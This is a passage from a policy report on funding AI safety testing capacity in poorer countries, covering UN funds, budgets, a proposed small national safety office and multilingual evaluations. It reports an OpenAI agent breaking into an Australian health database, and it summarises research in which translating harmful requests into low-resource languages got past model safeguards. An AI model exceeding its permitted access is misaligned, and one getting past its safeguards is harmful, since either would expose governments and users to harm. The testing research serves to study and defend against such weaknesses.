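Secretary-General António Guterres called for the fund again at a summit in India in February 2026, with a target of $3 billion. He described this as less than one percent of a single technology company's annual revenue, according to UN India. On 6 July he told the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting in Geneva, that he would "shortly submit" his recommendations to the General Assembly. In *Setting the Scene*, the United Nations' machine transcript of the opening session, he urges governments to support the fund but names no donor. He said private investment in AI infrastructure had reached almost half a trillion dollars the previous year, while public money for developing countries' AI capacity was "a rounding error". On 17 July in Shanghai, the recommendations were still to come, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026).

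It is unclear whether he has issued them since. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) records that the prime minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo backed a proposed capacity-building fund at the General Assembly in September. The United States was wary of the UN's wider role. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026). He was not speaking about the fund, but his remark does not suggest that a large American contribution is likely.

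In November 2026 the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. It ended with a call for governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also proposed regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that train and run most AI models, and asked for stronger institutions to deal with AI's risks. Xinhua did not mention any pledges of money.

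Guterres leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, 2026), so his successor will probably have to find the donors. The next Global Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, would be an obvious occasion to approach them.

The UN's other proposal has moved faster. By July 2026 more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a Global Network for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building, which is meant to share knowledge and make training easier to get. A government can join by nominating an institution it already has. This costs much less than contributing to a fund, which helps explain the quick response. The network's value will depend on what these centres offer to countries without one.

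### Other programmes

Development banks, governments, foundations and companies have also announced programmes. The sums below are announced amounts or targets, and most sponsors have published little about how much of the money has arrived.

| Programme | Main sponsors | Sum announced | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 10 Billion Initiative | African Development Bank and UNDP | $10 billion sought | Developing AI in Africa |
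| Africa AI fund | Global AI Summit on Africa, 2025 | $60 billion sought | AI industries, skills and infrastructure |
| AI for Development | Britain, Canada, the Gates Foundation and others | £80 million | University laboratories, African languages, national rules |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China | Not known | Sharing technology, training and work on rules |
| Current AI | France, foundations and companies | $400 million, with a target of $2.5 billion | Public data, open tools and accountability |
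| Horizon 1000 | Gates Foundation and OpenAI | $50 million | AI in African health clinics |
| Google's Africa programme | Google | $37 million | Research, skills and infrastructure |

Adding these figures together would be misleading. The two largest are fundraising goals, and much of the money could be loans or private investment instead of grants. The UN's financing study warned that in several cases sponsors had announced funds without clearly saying where the money would come from. The study also noted that even if the $60 billion fund covered all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere might get nothing from the new programmes.

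AI for Development is the current programme most like the old biosafety project. Britain announced the expanded programme at its AI safety summit in November 2023, with Canada's International Development Research Centre as the main partner. It aimed to help at least ten African countries create sound rules for AI, set up or expand at least eight university laboratories and make AI work in 46 African languages. The ten-country target counts frameworks, as UNEP did, but writing rules is only one of the programme's aims. The laboratories could also train people who will still be there when a government needs advice, which UNEP's one-off grants seldom did.

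China presents its programme as an answer to unequal access to AI. In 2024 it promised to hold ten training workshops for developing countries by the end of 2025. In July 2024 it won UN General Assembly support for a resolution on AI capacity building, and a year later it proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization, to be headquartered in Shanghai.

Germany's aid agency trains policymakers in AI governance through a five-part course. Officials work through scenarios and draft documents they could use at home, such as guidelines for buying AI systems. According to the United Nations, more than 87 percent of graduates "implemented national AI strategies" within 18 months. A single official rarely implements a national strategy, so the figure probably means that graduates worked on one. It does not measure what the strategies changed.

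### How much goes to safety

These programmes pay for six main things:

- Computing power, meaning chips, data centres and rented time on other people's machines.
- Skills, from basic courses for the public to training for engineers.
- Data, including recordings and texts in local languages.
- Adoption, such as putting AI tools into clinics, schools and farms.
- Regulation, which covers national strategies, laws and training for officials.
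- Safety testing, which means checking how a system behaves and whether somebody could misuse it.

Few international sponsors publish a budget divided this way. India's government published one for its own IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme it approved in March 2024. The dollar figures use a rate of 83 rupees to the dollar.

| Part of the IndiaAI Mission | Million dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
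| Computing power | 550 | 44.0% |
| Centre for developing Indian models | 238 | 19.0% |
| Finance for start-ups | 234 | 18.7% |
| Skills | 106 | 8.5% |
| Applications | 83 | 6.6% |
| Data platform | 24 | 1.9% |
| Administration | 12 | 1.0% |
| Safe and trusted AI | 2.5 | 0.2% |

India planned to spend more than 200 times as much on computing power as on safe and trusted AI, which had a budget of about $500,000 a year for a country of 1.4 billion people. The ratio somewhat exaggerates the imbalance, because chips are expensive and a good test may need only a few people and some rented computers. But the safety budget also covered work such as detecting bias and protecting privacy, so only part of it could go to testing for serious risks.

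For the international programmes, it is impossible to calculate even roughly what share of the money goes to safety testing. Sponsors use words such as "responsible", "trusted" and "governance" for work that may include ethics courses, data protection, copyright or a national strategy. Some of this work would help a government oversee AI. AI for Development and Current AI both have aims related to oversight, but their headline figures do not list safety testing separately. Horizon 1000 will presumably have to check that its clinical tools work, but it supplies those tools, so its checks will not be independent. A few million dollars can therefore be clearly traced to independent safety testing in developing countries, compared with the billions that programmes advertise.

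### Why access comes first

Access and oversight take different kinds of work. Suppose a foundation gives Tavoria's health ministry a chatbot that answers nurses' questions about pregnancy. An access programme would count the clinics connected and the nurses using the chatbot, and could report success after connecting 300 clinics. To oversee the chatbot, someone would have to test its answers. Local midwives might write 200 test questions and find that it answers 184 correctly in English but only 142 in the national language. The government would then need the power to make the supplier fix the problem or to withdraw the chatbot from the clinics.

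Adapting AI for local use and testing its safety share some costs. A university with its own chips and engineers can adapt a model for farmers and also test one for the government. But having those resources does not make anyone responsible for testing, or give them the right to demand information from a foreign company. A ministry that has just launched a popular AI service may also be reluctant to pay for a study of the service's faults.

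Many governments have good reasons to want access first. Guterres said in Shanghai that a third of the world's people are still offline. Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026) reports that the IMF has estimated AI could enlarge sub-Saharan Africa's economy by about 4 percent over the next decade under the right conditions. Voters notice a new service much sooner than a prevented harm. A small country may also doubt that its tests would change how an American or Chinese company builds a model.

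Some leaders also suspect that rich countries will use safety as a reason to keep the technology for themselves. Nigeria's vice president told the General Assembly in September 2026, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." Pakistan's foreign minister took the calls to slow down frontier AI seriously but warned that slowing down "must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Bangladesh asked for technology transfer, skills and affordable access, and India defended each country's right to develop its own models. India's spending, at least, is consistent with its speech, although speeches at the UN are a poor guide to budgets.

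Sponsors have their own reasons to fund access to AI. The United Nations tells potential donors that neglected regions will become "new markets" once they have AI infrastructure and tools. A company may gain customers by paying for training in its own products, but funding an independent test may bring it bad publicity.

Other governments see the two goals as inseparable. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, argued in Bridgetown that a country cannot protect its people if it cannot understand and regulate AI systems, according to *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026), a Chinese report on the summit. Mottley has also said that every state should help to shape the rules for AI. South Africa's foreign minister made the same demand for Africa, and Congo's foreign minister said developing countries should not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". Countries benefit from helping to write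 international rules, but they also need people at home who can tell whether companies follow them.

In its first report in July, the UN's scientific panel on AI warned that poorer nations might be unable to build, inspect or audit the systems they depend on, according to The Next Web (2026). The panel's 40 experts assess evidence but set no rules. They counted more than 40 sets of AI governance rules and ethical guidelines around the world but found that hardly anyone had tested whether these worked. Companies still ran many of the safety assessments of their own products.

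### The UN panel's brief on capacity

The panel returned to the subject in a short brief just before the Bridgetown summit. It mainly concluded that a country can benefit from AI without building a frontier model. The country can use an existing system, adapt a model that anyone may download, or develop a narrower tool for one task. The choice should depend on the problem and the country's resources and priorities, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026).

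The panel based this partly on health and agriculture, where tools for specific tasks already had documented benefits. It considered the effect of frontier models on whole economies still uncertain. It also found that developers could adapt language models at modest cost with rented computers and carefully chosen local data. Data had the highest value for reuse but attracted the least investment. India's plan fits this pattern, since it gave its data platform less than 2 percent of the money.

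The evidence on languages is the most relevant to safety. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* reports that AI systems perform much worse in many languages that are scarce in their training data, and that their safety protections are easier to get around in some of these languages. A chatbot that refuses to give dangerous instructions in English may therefore give them in a language its developer hardly tested. The panel recommended developing test questions with native speakers, which would let a government see how a system performs for its own population. Few foreign companies have a strong commercial reason to develop such tests for a language with a small market, so they are a good candidate for public money.

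The panel also said that the numbers of chips, models and trainees measure only part of a country's AI capacity, because countries also need institutions that can evaluate and govern AI. The main lesson of the biosafety programme is similar.

The panel's advice on avoiding risk is less convincing. It suggested that countries could "sidestep many AI risks" by using narrower or adapted systems while making sure that frontier models have effective guardrails. A narrow tool for reading X-rays has fewer ways to go wrong than a general chatbot, but retraining an open model on new data can weaken its developer's safety training, even when the new data are harmless. A government also cannot avoid frontier models just by not buying them, because its citizens can use them on their phones and AI agents can reach its computers from abroad. In September 2026 Australia's prime minister disclosed that an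 OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

### Institutes in developing countries

An AI safety institute tests AI systems for serious risks and advises its government. Britain and the United States set up the first ones in November 2023, and very few developing countries have followed. The table also includes bodies that do part of this work.

| Country | Body | Known money | Powers over companies |
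|---|---|---|---|
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute, announced January 2025 | Share of the $2.5 million for safe and trusted AI | None of its own |
| Kenya | No separate institute when it joined the international network | Not known | None specific to AI testing |
| Malaysia | National AI Office, opened December 2024 | About $2.3 million to start | None of its own; coordinates policy |
| China | China AI Safety and Development Association, launched February 2025 | Not known | None of its own |
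| Brazil | National Data Protection Authority | Covers all its data protection work | Can fine companies and stop them using personal data |

India's institute is a hub that gives research projects to universities and other partners. This avoids the cost of a large central laboratory and uses skills India already has. The government's AI guidelines of November 2025 gave the institute a technical and advisory role, so it has little direct power over a company that refuses to cooperate. Britain's institute also began without legal powers and tested models by agreement with their developers, but Britain had set aside £100 million for the work at the start, which made the institute a capable partner for the companies. India has not published a staff number that would allow a proper comparison.

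Kenya was the only developing country among the ten founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, launched in San Francisco in November 2024, although it had no separate institute. India, which had not yet announced its own institute, was not a founding member. In December 2025 the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes had already dropped "Safety" from their names.

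Membership did let Kenya take part in joint testing. In 2025 the network published a test of how well language models' safeguards held up in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu. The safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English, as the UN panel also found later. Shared tests cost each country much less than designing its own, and they give officials regular practice, which many biosafety assessors never had.

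In October 2025 the leaders of ASEAN, South-East Asia's main intergovernmental organisation, agreed to set up a regional AI safety network. The network could help members too small to support their own institute, if it gets staff and a budget.

Brazil's data protection authority, though not an AI safety institute, has used a power that the others in the table lack. In July 2024 it ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train AI models and threatened a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) for each day it didn't comply. Meta stopped, and the authority let it resume at the end of August after the company agreed to tell users what it was doing and give them a simpler way to object. The fine was tiny for a company of Meta's size, so the order probably worked because Brazil is a large market and the authority had a clear law behind it.

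## What a national AI safety office in a poorer state could do

Brazil has more than 200 million people and an authority that can enforce its data protection law. Most poorer states have smaller markets and weaker laws, but they could still open an AI safety office not much bigger than a national ozone unit. The table shows what six possible jobs would require and whether a staff of five could do them.

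| Job | Staff and skills | Access | Legal power | Nearest precedent | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | One officer with cybersecurity training | An address companies know, contacts in ministries | A duty to report helps | Biosafety contact points for accidental releases | Yes, but many incidents will go unreported |
| Local-language tests | Two testers, paid native speakers | Ordinary paid access | None | The local part of a crop risk assessment | Yes |
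| Purchase conditions | A lawyer who knows procurement | Trial use before signing | A finance ministry rule | Conditions on importing modified seed | Yes, with ministers' support |
| Help for other regulators | A lawyer and a tester | Records the regulators can demand | Existing laws | Ozone units working with customs | Yes, where those regulators work |
| Frontier model tests | Dozens of specialists | Unreleased models, large computers | A law or the developer's consent | Expert committees that small states could not fill | No, except as a partner |
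| Enforcement abroad | Lawyers and investigators | Evidence held by foreign companies | A law and something to withhold | The ozone treaty's trade ban | Rarely |

### Incident reports

An incident officer would take reports of AI failures from hospitals, banks, the public and foreign companies, check them, and pass them to whoever could act. Australia had far more staff for this than a poorer state would have, and it still learned very late that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health portal.

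Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from emails and texts that the government released to parliament. The agent, researching medical spending, got into the portal on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September OpenAI emailed the agency that runs Medicare, using an inbox for security tips from the public. Agency staff first saw the email nearly 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident nine days after the email.

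The news therefore took 92 days to reach the institute. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to find the incident and another 29 to report it, so a better-organised Australian office could have saved at most nine days.

A legal duty to report could shorten the 29 days. Australia's government now plans to require companies to report AI breaches and to create a regulator (The Express Tribune, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, 2026), and it promises "significant penalties" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). The review behind these plans was more cautious, recommending that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" (Bot Mutiny, *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*, 2026). A deadline does little about the first 54 days, because a company cannot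 report a breach it has not noticed.

A poorer state should appoint an incident officer, since the post costs little and someone has to read incoming reports. Keeping contact details up to date seems to be difficult, as 25 Parties to the Cartagena Protocol have not supplied full details of a contact for accidental releases of living modified organisms. The officer would probably learn most from people in the country, such as a nurse who noticed that a chatbot had given the wrong dose.

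### Testing in local languages

AI developers do most of their safety work in English. A small office could test how their systems behave in the languages its citizens speak. It would need no new law to do this, because anyone who pays for a system can send it questions.

The systems tend to be weakest in "low-resource" languages, those with little digital text to train on. In a 2023 experiment, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated unsafe English requests into such languages. The share that got past GPT-4's safeguards rose from under 1 percent to 79 percent, as *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts.

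That result is out of date for the best models. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) compared English with four low-resource languages and found that translation alone no longer made harmful answers significantly more likely. In *TukaBench* (2026), a set of tests in African languages, GPT-5.2 gave fewer harmful answers than the older GPT-4o and misunderstood fewer questions. *AfriGuard* (2026) gave the newer GPT-5.6 Luna an average score of 92.1 percent for its answers to safety prompts in African languages, though the judge was another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and may have been too generous.

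Older and smaller models do worse, and a ministry or local company with little money may well choose one. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) tested several in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Three models that anyone can download (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Aya 101) refused many harmful requests in English but none in Yoruba. GPT-4o Mini's refusal rate was 46 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English. *LSR* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90 percent of harmful requests in English but only 35 to 55 percent in four West African languages. However, the study used only 14 test prompts, so one answer could change a rate by seven points.

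A model that fails to refuse may not have understood the request. In *TukaBench*, switching from English to an African language mainly produced more answers that missed the point, and did not consistently produce more harmful ones. According to the Yoruba study, a low rate of harmful answers also often reflected poor comprehension. A model that understands Yoruba poorly could therefore become more dangerous as its Yoruba improves, if its safety training does not keep up. This isn't inevitable, since Gemini 2.0 Flash understood all three languages in the study well and still gave few harmful answers.

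Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked for the cause inside four small open models. As a model reads a prompt, it represents the text as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists for harmful English prompts and for safe ones, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference, *r*(English), shows how the model separates harmful requests from harmless ones in English. They did the same for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, then calculated how much of the English pattern each language kept:

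share kept = [*r*(English) · *r*(other language)] ÷ [*r*(English) · *r*(English)] × 100

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. A score of 100 percent would mean that the model makes the English distinction just as strongly in the other language, and zero that it doesn't make it at all. The researchers list scores for three of the models. For directly translated prompts, 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language scored below 10 percent, and the other, Swahili in Llama, scored 27 percent. This helps explain why English safety training carries over so poorly, but the researchers measured the models' internal numbers, not their answers, and much larger models may behave differently.

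Translated English tests also miss local dangers. *TukaBench* exposed more failures with prompts written around local culture than with translated ones. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, found that African languages had fewer safety tests than languages of other regions. It cites a model that recommended toxic local products to Hausa speakers as safe. A tester in Kano is more likely to think of asking about those products than one in California.

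### What the joint tests involved

The international network of AI safety institutes has shown that a small team can do this work. In a ten-language test, Singapore's institute ran two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, on questions about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime, and on attempts to trick the models into breaking their rules. There were about 700 prompts per language. Institutes in other countries translated or checked more than 6,000 prompts, and native speakers judged the answers. Kenya's team, which handled Kiswahili, had four people, judging by the list of contributors.

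*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model gave acceptable answers 85.1 percent of the time on average and the other 73.7 percent. Every language came within roughly 10 to 15 percent of the English result. The safeguards were weakest against trick prompts, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model handled only about half of these acceptably. Japan has plenty of digital text, so weak safeguards are a problem for richer countries too.

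The Kenyan team's notes are more useful to a government than the averages. One model refused to give illegal instructions in Kiswahili but included some of the steps anyway. Another answer contained a promise not to reveal a secret word, followed by the word itself. Some replies came back in English or a mixture of the two languages. In several categories, the two models' Kiswahili results differed sharply, by up to 31 percentage points, so the test could have helped a ministry choose between them.

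The network then tested AI agents, which can use tools such as email and payment systems. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks in each of nine languages, covering fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks. The better model passed 46 percent of the tasks on average, and the other passed 23 percent. An agent could fail by doing harm, but also by refusing a harmless request or being unable to finish it, so the failure rates overstate the danger. Agents did only slightly better in English than in other languages, and in some categories they did no better.

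These tests were small, and each reported result came from a single run. An office could improve on them by repeating the same tests every year on the systems that people in the country use, and publishing the results. This would keep its staff in practice and give donors something they could check.

A national office should probably start safety testing in one or two widely spoken languages. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) sorts African languages into four levels by how ready they are for safety tests. For languages at the lower levels, an office would have to create much of the test material itself.

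### Conditions on government purchases

Test results are more useful when a supplier has a reason to act on them. A government that is about to pay for a system can insist on a local-language test before it signs, notice of any version change, a named contact for incidents and the right to cancel. It can often set these terms through a finance ministry rule, which avoids the wait for parliament that delayed many biosafety laws for years.

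The UN's scientific panel has recommended testing AI systems in local languages and dialects before public services use them (Boechat 2026, *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems*). Boechat also reports that even in the OECD, whose members are mostly rich, only 39 percent of countries require a risk assessment before a system goes into use, though 83 percent have a body responsible for AI in government.

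In Tavoria, the health ministry's chatbot answered 142 of 200 questions correctly in the national language, or 71 percent, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. If the contract required 90 percent, the chatbot would clearly have failed, and the ministry could withhold payment until the supplier fixed the problem. A sensible contract would also list questions that the chatbot must never get wrong, such as what to do about heavy bleeding in pregnancy.

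But a rule that covered only purchases would not have applied to Tavoria's chatbot, which was a gift from a foundation. It also would not apply to officials who paste documents into a free chatbot. The rule should therefore cover gifts and pilot projects, and ministers would have to be willing to turn down a free service that failed.

### Helping existing regulators

Many harms from AI already fall under laws on banking, medicines or personal data. The safety office could lend a lawyer and a tester to the agencies that enforce these laws, much as an ozone unit relies on customs officers to check cylinders.

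Suppose Tavoria's central bank suspects that a lending app discriminates against people from a border district. It orders the lender to run 500 pairs of invented applications, identical except that one has a home address in the capital and the other has one in the border district. The app approves 310 applications from the capital and 240 from the border district. The safety office can design the test and explain the result, but the central bank has to order it, and can also fine the lender or suspend its licence.

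The office can start testing software for existing regulators before the country has an AI law, just as Uganda's field trials of genetically modified crops went ahead under an older law on scientific research. But testing will achieve little where the regulator is weak. For example, if a central bank never inspects lenders, an offer to test their software won't make it start.

### Testing frontier models

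Testing whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid takes large computers and specialists in those fields. *UN's first global AI science panel* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the United States controls about three-quarters of the computing power behind the leading AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent. Testing also takes access to the model before release, ideally to a version without its usual safeguards. A developer has little reason to give that access to an office of five people in a country where it sells little.

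A poorer state that promised such tests would repeat a mistake from biosafety, where inexperienced countries wrote laws requiring expert committees they could not fill. It could still contribute people who know languages that staff at the larger institutes do not. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, argues in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that gaps between languages can open a way around safeguards against chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber threats. Someone has to judge whether a model's answer in Hausa is dangerous, though the larger institutes would need to vet anyone they trusted with the material.

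### Enforcing rules on foreign developers

Ozone officers can stop a cylinder at the border, but an AI service arrives over the internet. Its developer may have no office, staff or bank account in the country, and it holds most of the evidence. Even Australia learned of the Medicare breach only because OpenAI reported it.

A state with a small market can probably enforce only rules that cost companies little to follow. If 50,000 Tavorians each pay a developer $20 a month, the company earns $12 million a year there. It would probably agree to name a contact for incidents, but it might leave if the country demanded a separate version of its model that cost $15 million to build, leaving the government to explain the loss of service to 50,000 people. Until a small state can act together with larger ones, it is better off using its contracts and its control over local banks and hospitals.

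### What five people would cost

The budget below assumes salaries well above normal civil service rates in most poorer countries, because the Central Asian ozone units could not keep qualified staff on ordinary pay.

| Item | Dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Head of office | 45,000 |
| Two testers | 80,000 |
| Lawyer | 30,000 |
| Incident officer | 25,000 |
| Native speakers | 15,000 |
| Access to models and rented computers | 25,000 |
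| Travel and training | 30,000 |
| Premises, equipment and audit | 50,000 |
| **Total** | **300,000** |

The money for native speakers would pay for a test like the network's in three languages. Writing or adapting 2,100 prompts, 700 in each language, would cost $10,500 at $5 apiece. Testing two systems would produce 4,200 answers. Having two people read each answer would add $4,200, if each person reads 20 answers an hour and is paid $10 an hour.

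At $300,000 a year, the office would cost five times the minimum grant for an ozone unit. A hundred such offices would cost $30 million a year. They would also need advice and regular meetings, which in the ozone programme will cost almost 90 percent as much as the office grants. At the same proportion, the total would be about $56 million a year.

| | Million dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Ozone office grants, all countries | 15 |
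| 100 AI safety offices | 30 |
| The same offices with advice and networks | 56 |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | about 88 |
| Proposed Global Fund for AI, $3 billion over four years | 750 |

Britain's institute reports funding of about £66 million a year, nearly as much as 300 of these offices would cost. The hundred offices and their networks would take up about 7.5 percent of the proposed fund. The salaries are guesses, but even doubling the testers' pay would add only $8 million a year across all the countries. Finding and keeping 200 testers would be harder than funding them.

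### Sharing staff across a region

The money for 500 posts could instead pay for ten regional centres of 30 people each, plus two officers in every country. Each centre could then afford specialists, while the national officers dealt with incidents, contracts and other regulators.

The joint tests are good evidence that countries can share technical work. Singapore ran the systems and wrote the instructions, and each country judged answers in languages its staff knew. In an earlier exercise, more than 350 people from nine Asia-Pacific countries tested four models for bias, according to Singapore AISI's *Evaluation Report on "Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages"*. Neither project required governments to agree on what to allow, which was where regional cooperation on biosafety had usually stalled.

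States that share a language could also share tests. Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda, where Kiswahili is an official language, could use one set, although each would have to check it against its own laws. Canada's institute translated its Cantonese prompts for Hong Kong but judged the answers by Canadian law, and found that some of the tests no longer made sense.

Possible hosts for a centre include Kenya, Rwanda, Senegal and Trinidad and Tobago, which have already nominated institutions for the UN's capacity-building network, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*. The centre would still depend on its host government and on members paying their share. The ozone programme offers little evidence of how well this would work, because its regional teams advise national offices and do not replace them.

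### Letting AI do some of the work

A small office could use AI to translate prompts, sort incident reports and search contracts. Lemofouet and colleagues used the AI model Claude Sonnet to screen 242 studies for their review. It rejected 172, and the researchers' check found no useful studies among them.

Judging safety is harder for AI. In the ten-language test, an AI judge disagreed with people on more than 5 percent of answers in six languages, and on 18.9 percent in Japanese. Disagreements were more common when AI judges assessed agents, at 15 to 36 percent for one judge and 23 to 41 percent for another. They were generally most frequent in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so the judges were least reliable in some of the languages where human testers are hardest to find.

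An office could still save time by having staff check only some of the AI judge's ratings. In the Japanese results, human readers found 81 unacceptable answers among one model's 400. The AI judge caught 41 of them and raised no false alarms, so an office that relied on it alone would have reported about half the true rate. If staff instead read the 41 flagged answers and a random 100 of the other 359, they would probably find about 11 more unacceptable answers in the sample, which suggests about 40 among all 359. They would have read 141 answers instead of 400 and could estimate the total at about 80, though the true number might be anywhere from about 60 to 100.

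Newer judges are probably better than those in the joint tests, but an office can confirm this only by comparing their judgments with those of native speakers. It would need to repeat the comparison for each language and whenever it changed its judge.

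## Where funding for AI safety capacity would fall short

A hundred small AI safety offices, including advice and regular meetings, would cost about $56 million a year, which rich countries could easily afford. But ozone offices had other advantages besides steady grants. Their governments were legally required to cut the use of ozone-depleting chemicals by set dates, officials could count the chemicals, factories could switch to substitutes, and donors benefited whenever another country used less. For AI, most of these conditions are missing or only partly present.

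### What is binding today

Governments and companies have made three notable agreements on frontier AI since September 2026, none of them enforceable. The table lists them alongside the EU's law, which has penalties, and a UN proposal.

| Measure | Date | Who has joined | Can anyone enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Since August 2025 | 27 EU countries | Yes, with fines |
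| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | September 2026 | 32 states and the European Commission | No |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | September 2026 | The US president and six companies | No |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | November 2026 | 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders | No |
| UN framework for managing AI risks | Proposed November 2026 | Nobody yet | No |

The EU's rules apply to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Developers of the largest models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine them up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more. The rules place no obligations on poorer states outside the EU and do not entitle them to money.

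Under the White House accord, companies agreed to monitor their models, check that their controls work, hire an outside auditor and have a committee of independent directors oversee these steps. The auditors report to that committee, so a health ministry abroad gains no right to see their findings. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that President Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

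Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call on 9 November. They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026) but set no shared limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). Two weeks later, 18 national leaders had signed.

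The September call, which Norway and Finland started, comes closest to promising help. Its signatories, who include the presidents of Kenya and South Africa, want every region to have access to expertise and "trusted evaluation" (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026), but they did not say how much funding this would get or who would provide it.

In Bridgetown on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to develop a global framework within a year, Xinhua reported. The framework would include common approaches to testing, independent oversight and support for countries that need help to apply it, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026). A year would be very fast for a treaty, since governments took about three and a half years to negotiate the Cartagena Protocol. But the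 UN envoy Amandeep Singh Gill had already said that the framework is "not a treaty, it's not regulation" (Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026)). The deadline is therefore more realistic, but the framework would be weaker than a treaty because governments could ignore it without breaking a commitment.

Donors could start funding AI safety capacity without a treaty. The GEF approved its biosafety pilot in 1997, while governments were still negotiating the Cartagena Protocol. But voluntary funding could stop if a donor lost interest, and no treaty would oblige the donor to continue.

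### Counting computing power

Researchers looking for an AI equivalent of the ozone treaty's figures often suggest computing power. They can estimate how much a developer used to train a language model with a simple rule:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the short pieces of text that the model reads. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. EU law presumes that a model poses "systemic" risks if its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, and training this model on two trillion more tokens would exceed that threshold.

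Large training runs are fairly hard to hide because they need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. It may also be possible to build checks into the chips, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cautions that a national regulator and a treaty's inspectors would need those checks to do quite different things.

The training total measures size better than danger. A developer can make a finished model more capable by letting it work longer on each question, which adds nothing to the total. The total would also be zero for most poorer states. Tavoria, the invented country, trains no large models, so it would meet any limit every year even if all its hospitals relied on untested software.

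A more useful figure for an importing country would be the share of AI systems in its public services that have been tested locally. If Tavoria's ministries use 40 systems and its safety office has tested 26 of them this year, the figure is 65 percent. A verifier in another country could check the tests by putting a sample of the same questions to those systems, which is easier than inspecting refrigerant cylinders at a distant port.

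This figure has weaknesses too. The office could choose easy systems and easy questions, and a company might change its model between the test and the check. Governments would also need to agree on what counts as a failure. The United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026) reports that diplomats and experts who met in New York in February 2026 considered the lack of shared definitions of harm, safety thresholds and evaluation methods a major gap.

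The small number of producers is a better reason for optimism. About 40 companies develop the most capable models, according to Lawfare, and firms in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands dominate the supply of AI hardware. A treaty that bound a few governments could therefore cover most frontier AI development.

The ozone treaty won over India and China, its most important holdouts, by offering them money. The leading producers of AI, the United States and China, don't need grants to regulate their companies. Lawfare also points out that the countries with the hardware have little reason to give an international body much control over it. A capacity fund could help Tavoria, but it would give the main producers almost no reason to join.

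### Substitutes, costs and trade

A refrigerator filled with propane keeps food as cold as one filled with an HFC, but with AI the dangerous ability is often the one that customers want. A model that finds weaknesses in software can help a bank repair its systems or help a thief break into them, so removing the ability also removes a useful product. The narrower tools that the UN's scientific panel recommended are enough for some jobs, but a civil servant who wants one system for letters, translation and spreadsheets has no comparably safe alternative.

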